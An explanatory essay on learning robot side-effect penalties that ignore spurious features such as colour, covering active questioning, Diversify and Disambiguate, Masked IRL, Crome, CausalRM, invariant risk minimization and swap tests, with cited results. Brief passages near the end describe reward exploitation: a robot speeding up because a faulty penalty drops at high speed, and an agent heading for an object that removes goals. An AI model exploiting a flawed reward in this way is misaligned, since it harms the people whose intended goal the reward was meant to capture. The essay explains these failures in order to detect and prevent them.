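### Allowing for the person's own uncertainty

People make mistakes, and some questions are harder than others. The usual criterion for choosing a question q is its *expected information gain*:

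gain(q) = H(answer) − average over rules of H(answer given the rule)

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) explains the first term as the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, and the second as the person's own uncertainty when answering. A good question is therefore easy for the person to answer but has an answer the robot can't predict.

A question that splits the rules evenly gives 1 bit of information if the owner always answers correctly, 0.53 bits if the owner answers wrongly 10% of the time, and only 0.12 bits at 30%. If a question about a familiar object splits the rules one to four and the owner always answers it correctly, it gives 0.72 bits, so it is better than an evenly split question about a strange object that confuses the owner.

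An older criterion, *volume removal*, picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared it with information gain, using simulated users and studies where each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion. Information gain led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, and to faster learning.

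*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses expected information gain to choose questions for a person who is designing a reward. In its example, Alice sets up a program to buy flights and forgets to penalize overnight ones, because the program never chose one during training. The program then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice reveals the missing preference. Mindermann and colleagues note that options that differ in many features are hard to compare, because some differences favour one option and some favour the other. This is a reason to change only one or two attributes, even when a bigger change would split the rules more evenly.

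### Letting trained models disagree

So far the designer has had a list of attributes. A network trained on camera images has no such list, but several networks can supply candidate rules if they agree on the training examples and disagree on other images.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head learns to predict the training labels. The heads also make predictions for a second set of images without labels, and training reduces the following total:

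errors on labelled images + λ₁ · (mutual information between heads on unlabelled images) + λ₂ · (a term that stops a head giving everything the same label)

*Mutual information* measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. Suppose the unlabelled images show blue glass vases, clear glass bowls, blue plastic cups and red rubber balls in equal numbers. If one head responds to fragility and the other to blue, their mutual information is zero. If both respond to fragility, it is 1 bit, even if one always predicts the opposite of the other. Two heads that always disagree still use the same feature, so Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement.

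The program then asks a person to label the images on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Here it would ask about a clear bowl or a blue cup, and one correct label would be enough to choose between the two heads.

The main test used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In the labelled images, every waterbird was in front of water and every landbird in front of land. The score was accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, such as waterbirds on land. With two heads, the method scored 82.4%. Two separately trained networks scored 34.8%, and using labels to pick the better one raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background. On the joined pictures of digits and vehicles, where ordinary networks had relied entirely on the digit, the method exceeded 75% accuracy and needed only one label to find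 the better head.

The method needs unlabelled images that show each feature without the other, such as pictures of clear bowls and blue cups, though nobody has to have reacted to them. One of the heads must also have learned the right rule. If the owner cares about things that are fragile or blue, a fragility head will be wrong about the cup and a blue head will be wrong about the bowl. Asking about both would produce a tie, which is a sign that the designer should train more heads.

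A single network's uncertainty is a poor guide to which questions to ask. Many active-learning methods request labels where the current model is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows why this fails when there are spurious features. A network that has learned to penalize touching blue things will predict with high confidence that a clear bowl is harmless, so these methods won't request a label for the one object that would correct it.

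The remedy uses information about where each example came from, such as the camera or region. The program averages the model's uncertainty over the examples from each source, then asks mostly about examples from the sources with the highest averages. In one test with 4,000 coloured digits from four sources, a tenth of the digits had the usual link between colour and label reversed, and all of these came from one source. The table shows how many labels each method needed.

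| Method | 70% accuracy on the worst group of digits | 90% accuracy on the worst hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain source | 106 | 66 |
| Equal numbers from every source | 360 | 464 |
| Most uncertain single images | 736 | 370 |
| Random images | Not reached | Not reached |

The last column comes from real tissue images from five hospitals, where the task was to detect cancer. The advantage shrank when each source contained a mixture of usual and reversed examples, and was small when the spurious feature was harder to learn than the real one. These results are for image classifiers, and few owners will answer 66 questions. The method would suit a manufacturer that collects reactions from many homes and treats each home as a source.

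Sometimes no existing scene separates the candidate features, as in a room where all the fragile objects, and only those, are blue. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates new scenes instead. It samples several reward functions that are still plausible, plans the best route under each, and finds the pair of routes whose comparison would be most informative. An outer search repeats this with different scene settings, such as object positions or types of terrain, and keeps the most informative comparison. In simulated tabletop and delivery tasks, this method learned more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods. The search can vary only what the designer has made adjustable, so it could place a clear bowl on the robot's route only if its catalogue included one.

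### Asking for the reason

Asking why the vase is worse to knock over than the ball can reveal at once which of the five attributes is responsible. If the five are equally likely, a truthful answer provides log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information.

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, tested this on driving styles. People compared two simulated drives, then said which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for their preference. The program assumes that people name feature f with a probability proportional to

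exp(β · θ_f · |difference in f between the drives|)

where θ_f is the feature's weight in the person's reward and β measures how reliably the person answers. Applied to the vase and the ball, suppose that fragility accounts for a difference of 2 and the other four attributes for none. With β = 1, the program expects the owner to name fragility 65% of the time. It therefore treats the answer as strong evidence, without treating it as proof.

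In a pilot study, people also compared drives more consistently when they had to give a reason. Their estimated reliability rose from 1.6 to 5.65, which raises the chance of choosing a drive that is better by 0.5 from 69% to 94%. However, the questions may have been easier because the program picked drives that differed in only a few features.

Ten students then answered 20 questions of each type and judged the resulting driving in ten new situations. They preferred the car that had learned from reasons 74% of the time. In simulations, allowing the answer "I don't know" raised the probability that the program assigned to rewards close to the true one, in one case from about 0.6 to 0.8. But when the program tried to predict these answers while choosing its questions, that probability fell to 0.23, which surprised Basu and colleagues.

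The features a person leaves out of a reason are also informative. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) assume that a feature the person doesn't mention is irrelevant to that comparison. The program then swaps the unmentioned features between the two options and keeps the person's preference. If the owner says that the vase is worse "because it's fragile", each of the other four attributes can be swapped or left alone, which turns one comparison into 2⁴ = 16. In one of the 15 new comparisons, the worse object shares only its fragility with the vase, as the clear bowl does.

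The assumption is risky. If the owner minds an accident only when the object is fragile and belongs to a guest, but doesn't mention the guest, eight of the 15 new comparisons will be wrong. In those eight, the fragile object belongs to the household, so the owner would mind neither accident.

The experiments used mushrooms with six features and flights with eight. A study tested 36 people, 12 for each type of question. Rewards learned from comparisons, feature preferences and descriptions together were more accurate than those learned from comparisons alone, particularly when few features mattered. Adding descriptions didn't make the task significantly longer or more frustrating than comparisons alone. People who had to state a preference on every feature, without describing which ones were important, took longer.

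People also give reasons without being asked. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, paired 104 teachers with 104 learners in a game about collecting coloured shapes. Only the teachers knew what each shape was worth, and they could write whatever they liked between rounds. Teachers gave praise or criticism in 63% of rounds and descriptions such as "yellow is bad" in 34%.

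Sumers and colleagues then built three artificial learners and paired them with new human teachers. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Uses only what the teacher explicitly says | 34.7% |
| Neural network trained on the human games | 35.0% |
| Also lowers the value of features the teacher doesn't mention | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

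In separate tests, the best artificial learner scored 58.2% with only descriptions and 50.4% with only praise and criticism. The neural network handled negative descriptions badly because teachers rarely used them, which is a problem for a side-effect penalty because objections are usually negative descriptions. Lowering the value of everything unmentioned works in a game about what to collect, but it would make a household robot avoid everything its owner hadn't talked about. A penalty should instead move the weights of unmentioned features towards zero.

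The program can also tell the person where its estimates are uncertain. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start with a person's demonstrations and sort the features into three groups: those the person taught well, those the person taught badly, and those a language model classifies as irrelevant. The program keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes the third has weights near zero. It then asks mostly about the badly taught features. In simulations, this improved the learned reward by 13.0% after five questions, compared with a standard method.

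In a study with 12 people, this starting point and a sentence naming the uncertain feature each improved the learned reward, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer. But someone who considers only one feature gives no information about how it compares with the others. In some simulations, performance peaked after a few such questions and then declined. Asking the vase's owner to think only about fragility might show that fragility matters, but not whether it justifies a detour of two moves or nine. And if the language model wrongly puts ownership in the irrelevant group, the program is unlikely to ask about it. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the grouping carry over into the learned reward.

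### Asking about a detour

A contrastive query can also start from what the robot did. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for robots that fail in a new setting. The person demonstrates the right behaviour, and the program looks for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act that way. It then shows the person both versions of the scene and asks whether the changed feature should matter.

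Suppose the robot takes a pointless detour round a blue plastic cup, and the owner demonstrates the direct route. The program finds that the robot would have gone straight past a red cup, so it asks the owner whether colour should make a difference. If the owner says no, the answer shows that the penalty was false and that colour caused it. This works only if the owner notices the detour.

The smallest change shows what the robot responds to, which is hard for people to guess. In a pilot study, five people tried to identify the features behind a robot arm's failures, and none did better than chance. In the main study, 20 people gave 240 responses to 12 tasks in three simulated settings. They were significantly more likely to identify the changed feature when they saw the altered version. When their assigned goal made that feature important, they correctly said so 79% of the time. The method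 relied on a program that could edit the scene and on trying every possible edit, which may be impractical in a cluttered home.

### When the answers mislead

Changing one attribute often changes another. A vase that tips over on the floor may not break, so an owner who objects only to breakage might say this is fine. The designer would then conclude that the owner objects only when the vase is fragile and on a table. Asking "Would you mind if the robot broke this?" avoids the problem by specifying the outcome. The effect of replacing glass with plastic is harder to isolate, because plastic also makes the vase cheaper and removes the danger of sharp pieces. Asking about an expensive plastic vase that cracks and a cheap glass one that shatters can separate these reasons.

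Some combinations of features are odd or impossible. If the designer's list includes both "glass" and "fragile", a question that removes only "fragile" has to describe a vase of unbreakable glass. The owner may not believe in such a vase and may answer as though it could shatter. Often the designer can skip the question, because the robot will never meet the object it describes. Peng and colleagues raise the related problem that someone may prefer footballs to basketballs without having any preference about size, colour or bounce. In that case, asking about each feature separately won't reveal the reason.

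An answer also depends on the background that the question holds fixed. An owner might care about a guest's book only while the guest is staying, or accept noise in the afternoon but not at night. For this reason, the 2024 mushroom study treated an unmentioned feature as irrelevant only to the values in that comparison. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) learns how the importance of a feature changes with context. Its simulated tests used 100 questions when context affected one feature, assuming the person could say which one, and 300 when context affected three. A designer who can ask only a few questions can at least repeat the most important one in a different room or at a different time of day.

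People may not know their own reasons, and most of these studies can't show how often that happens. In the mushroom, coloured-shape and robot-failure studies, and in the study by Merker and colleagues, the researchers told participants which preferences to use. The driving study by Basu and colleagues used people's own preferences, but it measured whether they liked the result, not whether the reasons they gave were true. Checking a stated reason against a case is therefore safer. If the owner says the vase mattered because it was fragile but doesn't mind about the clear bowl, either the reason is incomplete or the designer's list is missing an attribute.

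Ordinary mistakes add up too. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all five answers in the basic procedure will be right only 59% of the time. Asking about each attribute three times and taking the majority raises this to 87%. Repeating the same question would probably produce the same mistake, so the designer should vary the objects, for example by testing blue with a vase, a lamp and a plate.

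## Training a penalty to ignore irrelevant features

Suppose the owner's answers establish that colour doesn't matter. The designer can build this into the penalty by deleting colour from the inputs, adding a term to the training loss that discourages sensitivity to colour, or adding training examples in which the colour changes and the label stays the same.

### Deleting the feature

Deleting colour is simple when it is a separate input, but every other ambiguity remains. In the earlier example, a learner that kept the sum of squared weights small gave each of the vase's five attributes a weight of 2. Without colour, the other four get 2.5 each. The penalty for breaking the clear bowl rises, but so does the penalty for knocking over a guest's rubber ball. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found the same effect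 in photographs of celebrities. Removing hair colour from a classifier that predicted lipstick made it less robust to changes in another spurious feature, earrings.

They also prove that deletion can increase errors even when the remaining features fully determine the right answer. Their smallest example can be adapted to a household. An owner sets a penalty of 10 for damaging fragile things and 10 for damaging keepsakes, and has insured both kinds. The only training example is a fragile thing that isn't a keepsake. With insurance as an input, the learner assigns 5 each to "fragile" and "insured", so an unbreakable keepsake gets a penalty of 5. Without the insurance input, the keepsake gets 0, which is further from the correct 10.

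### Penalizing sensitivity

Some features matter only in certain cases. The floor surface affects whether a vase breaks, but makes no difference to a rubber ball. For this reason, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) recommends keeping potentially misleading features and discouraging their use example by example. The method comes from *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). In simplified form, its loss is

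prediction error + λ · Σ_j (a_j · ∂f/∂x_j)²

Here f is the network's output, and a_j is 1 if someone has marked feature j as irrelevant to that example and 0 otherwise. The derivative ∂f/∂x_j measures how much the output changes when the feature changes very slightly, and λ sets the weight of the term.

A small derivative at the training examples doesn't guarantee that the network ignores the feature. Suppose b is 1 for blue objects and 0 for others, and the penalty is 10(3b² − 2b³). The derivative is zero at both values of b, so the extra term is zero, yet the penalty is 10 for blue objects and 0 for others.

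*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) addresses this by penalizing the largest derivative within a set distance of the example. In the blue example, a search that reached b = 0.5 would find a derivative of 15. The method raised accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points over earlier methods. Marking irrelevant features on 20% of the training examples was enough, and the quality of the marks mattered more than their number.

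### Changing the feature and keeping the label

The third approach, *counterfactual data augmentation*, needs altered copies of harmless cases as well as bad ones. Fifty-seven rules fit the owner's reactions to the blue vase and the red ball. Adding a clear glass copy of the vase, with the same objection, removes the 16 "and" rules that mention blue. The 41 left still include rules such as "fragile or blue". Adding a blue copy of the ball, still labelled harmless, removes another 15 and leaves exactly the 26 rules that don't mention colour.

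Peng and colleagues' program asked people about a robot's failures and used their answers to change its training data. If a person said that a mug's material was irrelevant, the program varied the material in the demonstrations, kept the robot's behaviour the same and retrained the robot.

Simple changes to images can work nearly as well as changes based on cause and effect. *RoCoDA* (2024) alters parts of a scene that have no causal effect on the right action. In one comparison, this method scored 71% with one camera and 94% with several. Random cropping and resizing scored 71% and 90%, and random colour changes scored 45% and 83%.

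A designer can also choose which copies to add, since more rooms with repainted walls won't improve a penalty that already ignores wall colour. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) generates pairs of scenes that differ in something irrelevant, measures which differences change the trained robot's action, and prioritises examples that cover the largest and most varied errors.

### Masked IRL

Marking irrelevant features by hand takes time. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use a language model instead. This model selects from a fixed list, unlike the language models that proposed new features.

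The robot's task is to carry a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state has 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the table's height. GPT-4o receives an instruction and a description of these numbers, then produces a mask that marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). An accurate mask for "Stay away from the laptop" keeps only the six numbers for the positions of the hand and the laptop.

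The reward network learns from demonstrations, each paired with an instruction ℓ, by inverse reinforcement learning. An additional loss penalizes any change in reward when an irrelevant number changes:

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here m_j is the mask for number j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise between 0 and 1 added to number j alone. The full objective is L_IRL + λ·L_mask, where L_IRL measures how poorly the reward explains the demonstrations. The researchers set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

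The simulated users cared about one to five things: the mug's angle and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. For each, a user could want more, want less or not care, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. The baseline, which received the same instructions and demonstrations but no masks, needed up to 4.7 times as much data to match Masked IRL. A version that set irrelevant numbers to zero needed up to 33% more.

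When an instruction is incomplete, such as "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the person meant. On six simple preferences, its suggestions included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time. The table shows the quality of the resulting masks. Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant, recall is the share of relevant numbers that the model marked, and F1 combines the two.

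| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified by the language model | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

F1 combines precision and recall, which affect a side-effect penalty differently. A mask with low precision keeps irrelevant features, so the penalty may still learn a shortcut, while one with low recall removes features that matter. Clarification improved precision a lot but didn't improve recall. At a recall of 0.882, a mask would on average remove about 0.7 of the six numbers needed to avoid the laptop.

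Two experts provided 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. The researchers measured *regret*, the difference in true reward between the best available trajectory and the one with the highest learned reward. Regret was 44.8% lower than the baseline's with masks from the language model and 59.4% lower with correct masks.

These experiments are about keeping a mug near things or away from them. The 19 numbers include neither colour nor ownership, so the results don't show how a language model would handle the instruction "Be careful with the blue vase". The model might treat colour as relevant simply because the instruction mentions it.

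### When a soft loss can correct a wrong mask

Deletion and the masking loss both beat the baseline when the masks were correct. Deletion did poorly with the language model's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues think this is because the network couldn't learn from relevant numbers that the mask had removed.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose breaking a fragile object should have a penalty of 10, and a mask wrongly marks fragility as irrelevant. After deletion, the penalty can't depend on fragility, whatever the owner does. With a soft loss, the learner chooses a weight w that minimizes

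(10 − w)² + λw

The best weight is 10 − λ/2. If λ is 4, fragile objects still get a penalty of 8. If λ is 20 or more, the weight is zero and the soft loss has the same effect as deletion.

Training can correct a mask that wrongly marks fragility as irrelevant only if some labels can't be explained without fragility. If every fragile object in training is blue, the learner can put the whole weight of 10 on blue, fit every label and incur no loss for using fragility. Even a tiny λ then produces the wrong side-effect penalty. A correct mask has an equally strong effect here, since marking blue as irrelevant moves the whole weight to fragility. The soft loss therefore gives little protection against a wrong mask when the designer most needs the mask.

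### Training on reasons

A stated reason can serve as a mask when the network has no separate input for each feature. In the experiment with large and small cubes, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues also tested ReCouPLe, a method that receives a reason with each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model converts the reason into a direction in the network's internal description of the robot's behaviour. ReCouPLe splits the reward into a part along that direction and a remainder, then trains the first part to explain the preference. A strict version also pushes the remainder to be equal for both options.

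The larger cube was always red in the "pick up" task and always blue in the "push" task. An ordinary network trained on images from both tasks scored only 16.7% on "pick up" after the researchers swapped the colours. The network received a description of the task, so it could learn a different colour for each task. The strict version of ReCouPLe scored 70.7%, and 96.0% when it trained on four tasks. With listed features, it scored 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons.

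The strict version works less well when several things matter. In another test, background colour was misleading and the reasons varied from one comparison to the next. Strict ReCouPLe scored 71.3% and 76.0% on two tasks with the colours swapped. A looser version, which only encourages the stated reason to count for more than everything else, scored 79.3% and 90.0%. If an owner says the vase mattered "because it's fragile" but also cares whose it is, the strict version would push the penalty to ignore ownership. A program wrote all the reasons in these experiments, so they were more reliable than an owner's are likely to be.

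### Reward models for language

Reward models that score chatbot answers similarly often favour long or well-formatted ones. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train reward models not to rely on such features, without listing them. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to identify qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite answers so that one quality gets better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

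Crome also takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question, so that neither is any use. The reward model should score them equally. If p is the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model, that a person prefers the first answer, the loss for such a tie is

−½[log p + log(1 − p)]

This is smallest, about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Crome's best average on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank answers, was 87.8%. An earlier method that also added artificial comparisons scored 82.5%, and ordinary training scored 81.2%. Scores improved most on the safety questions, from 74.7% with the earlier method to 87.1% with Crome. On a set of difficult chat questions, though, Crome did about three points worse than the earlier method in two of the six comparisons. Every version with ties did better than one without them.

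*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the network instead of the data. Its method, CausalRM, splits the network's internal description of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while training removes the information that makes this prediction possible. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original description.

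To test this, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. CausalRM's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than after training on unaltered data, while a standard reward model's was 11.4 points lower. CausalRM's scores also hardly varied with answer length.

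Crome's approach should carry over to physical side effects more easily than CausalRM's. A simulator can recolour a vase without changing anything else, whereas Srivastava and colleagues warn that paraphrasing an answer can accidentally change its content. The simulator can also replace the vase's glass with plastic to create a pair that differs in fragility. The physical counterpart of an unrelated question might be two rooms in which the robot disturbs nothing. Labelling these as a tie would train the penalty not to treat a blue vase as bad in itself, but wouldn't train it to ignore the vase's colour when the vase breaks.

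CausalRM has no such outside information about what matters. If blue predicts every objection in training, the second predictor can use it, so training will remove blue from the part that the reward ignores. The planted phrase was an imperfect clue, so the data contained evidence against it.

### Comparing homes

*Invariant learning* gets that evidence from several environments. It looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same everywhere. The best-known method is *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, explain its usual approximation, which minimizes

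Σ_e [R_e(f) + λ · (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²]

R_e(f) is the average error of the penalty f in environment e, and w multiplies all of f's outputs. The second term is zero if no rescaling of these outputs would reduce the error in any environment.

Suppose a penalty predicts whether the owner will object (+1) or not (−1) from one feature, coded +1 if present and −1 if absent. If the feature is blueness, it matches the owner's reaction 90% of the time in one home and 70% in another. With squared error, the best weight is 0.8 in the first home and 0.4 in the second. A shared weight of 0.6 is too small for the first and too large for the second, so invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes it. If the feature is fragility and it matches the reaction 85% of the time in both homes, a weight of 0.7 is best in both, so IRM does not penalize it.

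If blue were right 90% of the time in both homes, the extra term would also be zero at a weight of 0.8, and IRM would treat blue as reliable. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that the extra term is small whenever the network fits every training environment well, even if it relies on a spurious feature. Large networks can often fit every environment this well, which helps explain why IRM and its variants often do no better than well-tuned ordinary training.

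In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) apply IRM to inverse reinforcement learning by treating each demonstrator as an environment. In simulated walking tasks, they learned rewards from ten demonstrations, then used them to train new agents after changing physical properties such as body mass. Across a wide range of changes in body mass, IRM improved performance in three of the five tasks and didn't reduce it in the other two. But they chose the best strengths of the extra term separately for each task, and they didn't test misleading colours, only changes in physics.

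Treating each household member as an environment could also lead the method to discard an objection that only one person has, such as an objection to the robot moving books, because it isn't invariant across environments.

### When finding the reliable features is hard

Even training in varied environments may not be enough to make a penalty ignore irrelevant features. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases in which an exhaustive search would find the reliable features from a manageable amount of data, but no efficient algorithm can. The result depends on an unproved assumption that a related search problem is hard.

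In the simulations, four of 20 features were reliable, so an exhaustive search had to compare 4,845 sets of four features. This search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best efficient method, but with 200 features it would have to compare almost 65 million sets.

The paper also describes four situations in which the problem becomes easier:

- only a few features are reliable;
- a statistic that compares environments clearly separates reliable features from spurious ones;
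- simple correlations with the label vary between environments for spurious features but not for reliable ones;
- the two kinds of feature are uncorrelated within each environment.

The computational problem should rarely arise for a penalty with five listed attributes, because a program can check every combination of them. It's a greater concern for a network trained on camera images.

Too little variety among environments is a problem for both. In one of the paper's models, halving the difference between environments quadruples the data needed, and if the environments don't differ, no amount of data is enough. On photographs of birds, ordinary training scored 68% on the worst-performing group when the environments shared a strong link between bird and background. Switching to IRM raised this to 74%, while keeping ordinary training and weakening the shared link in the data raised it to 84%.

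A designer can check for variety among the homes by calculating each feature's correlation with the objections separately in each home. In the two-home example, blue's correlation is 0.4 in one home and 0.8 in the other, while fragility's is 0.7 in both. If no feature's correlation varies, visiting a different kind of home will probably help more than collecting more reactions in the same homes.

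### The cost of ignoring the wrong feature

All these methods produce penalties that miss side effects they should catch if the designer is wrong about which features are irrelevant. A penalty trained to ignore ownership will let the robot move a guest's suitcase as freely as the owner's. It will still pass tests that vary only the features the designer considers irrelevant.

Image classifiers show that a network can ignore too much. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that networks ignored many changes that mattered for the task. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that handwritten-digit classifiers designed to withstand small changes to an image sometimes gave the same answer even when such a change made people read a different digit.

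Whether to ignore a feature therefore depends on how likely it is to matter and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that keeping an irrelevant feature adds two unnecessary moves to each trip, while ignoring a relevant one causes damage as bad as 10 extra moves. If p is the probability that the feature matters, ignoring it is better only when 10p < 2(1 − p), or when p is below one in six. The designer can also give each feature its own λ, high for wall colour and low for ownership, so that the owner's later reactions can still correct the penalty.

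## Checking what a trained penalty responds to

A penalty may still depend on colour after training meant to prevent it. A designer can check for this before a robot acts on the penalty, starting with tests that take minutes and ending with a full training run in simulation.

### Swapping one feature at a time

A *swap test* gives the penalty two versions of the same event that differ in one feature and compares the outputs. Suppose the robot knocks a vase off the same table at the same speed in four scenes, and the penalty has these sizes (the numbers are invented):

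| | Blue | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Glass | 9 | 4 |
| Plastic | 6 | 1 |

The *main effect* of a feature is the average change in the penalty when the feature is added. Changing plastic to glass adds 3 for both blue and clear vases, so the main effect of fragility is 3. Changing clear to blue adds 5 for either material, so the main effect of blue is 5. The *interaction* is the difference between fragility's effect on blue vases and its effect on clear ones, here 3 − 3 = 0. This penalty depends more on colour than on fragility. If each move lowers the robot's reward by 1, the robot will take up to five extra moves to avoid the blue plastic vase but only three to avoid the clear glass one.

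The interaction is necessary for telling some rules apart, as four idealized penalties show:

| Penalty | Blue glass | Clear glass | Blue plastic | Clear plastic | Effect of fragile | Effect of blue | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Fragile and blue | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Fragile or blue | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −10 |

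The rules "fragile and blue" and "fragile or blue" have the same main effects. As with questions to the owner, removing one feature at a time wouldn't reveal an "or" rule, so the test should include the clear plastic vase.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that nearly fill such a table. The scores come from Robometer, a network that rates a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. The robot had to stack a bright red cube and ignore a near-red one. Stacking the correct cube scored 0.55 on average when it started in one position and 0.73 when it started in the other. Stacking the wrong cube from the second position scored 0.67. Changing the position therefore shifted the average score by 0.18, while changing the cube shifted it by only 0.06. These are averages over separate runs, so they are less precise than exact swaps.

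A good swap keeps everything else fixed. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) describes a method for creating "wrong object" scenes to train a reward model while keeping the robot's pose and the surrounding objects the same. If the robot is already holding something, the method replaces it with an object of a different category, main colour and outline. This could test whether a penalty depends on the object at all, but a change in the penalty wouldn't show which of the three differences caused it.

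The designer can change the location by moving the vase and the robot together to another room, and change the owner by editing the ownership record. If the penalty has no information about ownership, editing the record can't change its output. This is useful to know if the household cares about guests' things.

Swap tests cover only the features the designer thinks of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier methods for explaining language reward models, which rely on fixed lists of qualities such as clarity. It instead compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers, proposes a specific feature that explains the difference, and tests whether adding that feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. For a household penalty, the designer could compare the most and least penalized scenes, look for an unexpected difference, and swap that feature.

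### Small changes and large ranges

When a penalty has many inputs, a *saliency map* can suggest which ones to swap. It shows how strongly each input affects the penalty, usually by calculating the gradient ∂R_N/∂x_j, the change in the penalty per unit change in input j. For images, blurring one patch at a time and recording how much the penalty changes is often clearer.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied both methods to reward networks trained on correct rewards. In one grid, an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block. The network received pictures from before and after each move, and the correct rule needs both because the agent hides the goal when it stands on it. But the gradients were large only for the picture from after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave 0 whenever a goal was visible and 1 otherwise,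 so they altered the pictures to test this. The output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal and close to 0 when they added a second goal, even when the agent had reached one of the two.

In the video game Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the score display, which changes at the same moment as the reward. In Breakout, where the display changes one step later, the network relied on the ball instead.

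A wrong output doesn't always lead to wrong behaviour. In a grid with two goals, agents trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one. But Michaud and colleagues point out that the faulty reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed every goal, because the agent would head for that object.

A small gradient can also be misleading, because it measures the effect of a small change. Suppose the penalty for breaking glass is 10 − 0.05v, where v is the robot's speed in centimetres per second. If speeds in training stay below 20, speed lowers the penalty by less than 1. At 200, the penalty is zero, so a robot that can go that fast has an incentive to speed up before it hits the bowl. The designer should therefore multiply each gradient by the range of values the robot could reach, not the range in the training data. Testing the extreme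 values directly is also useful, since the gradient may be different there.

Tien and colleagues found the cause of Reacher's spinning by plotting the gradient for each input beside the range of values that input took as the agent acted. In Feeding, the clue was that the gradient for the spoon's position stayed positive behind the person's head, where it should have turned negative.

Another check is to add random noise to inputs that shouldn't matter. To test Masked IRL on a real robot, Hwang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the irrelevant inputs, repeated this five times and measured the variance of the reward. The variance was lower for Masked IRL than for the methods they compared it with. Such comparisons only work if the outputs are on the same scale, because dividing every output by ten cuts the variance to a hundredth without making the penalty depend any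 less on colour. Noise also suits positions better than yes-or-no features such as ownership, for which swapping the value is a clearer test.

Newer tools examine the inside of the network. *reward-lens* (2026) is an open-source library for reward models that score language. The last layer of these models computes the score by multiplying an internal representation of the answer by a list of weights. The library uses those weights to calculate how much each part of the network contributes to the score. It can also copy internal values from one answer to another to test whether they cause the difference in score. The same approach should work for a penalty network that outputs a single number, but the library's tests covered only two language reward models.

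### Measuring the distance between two penalties

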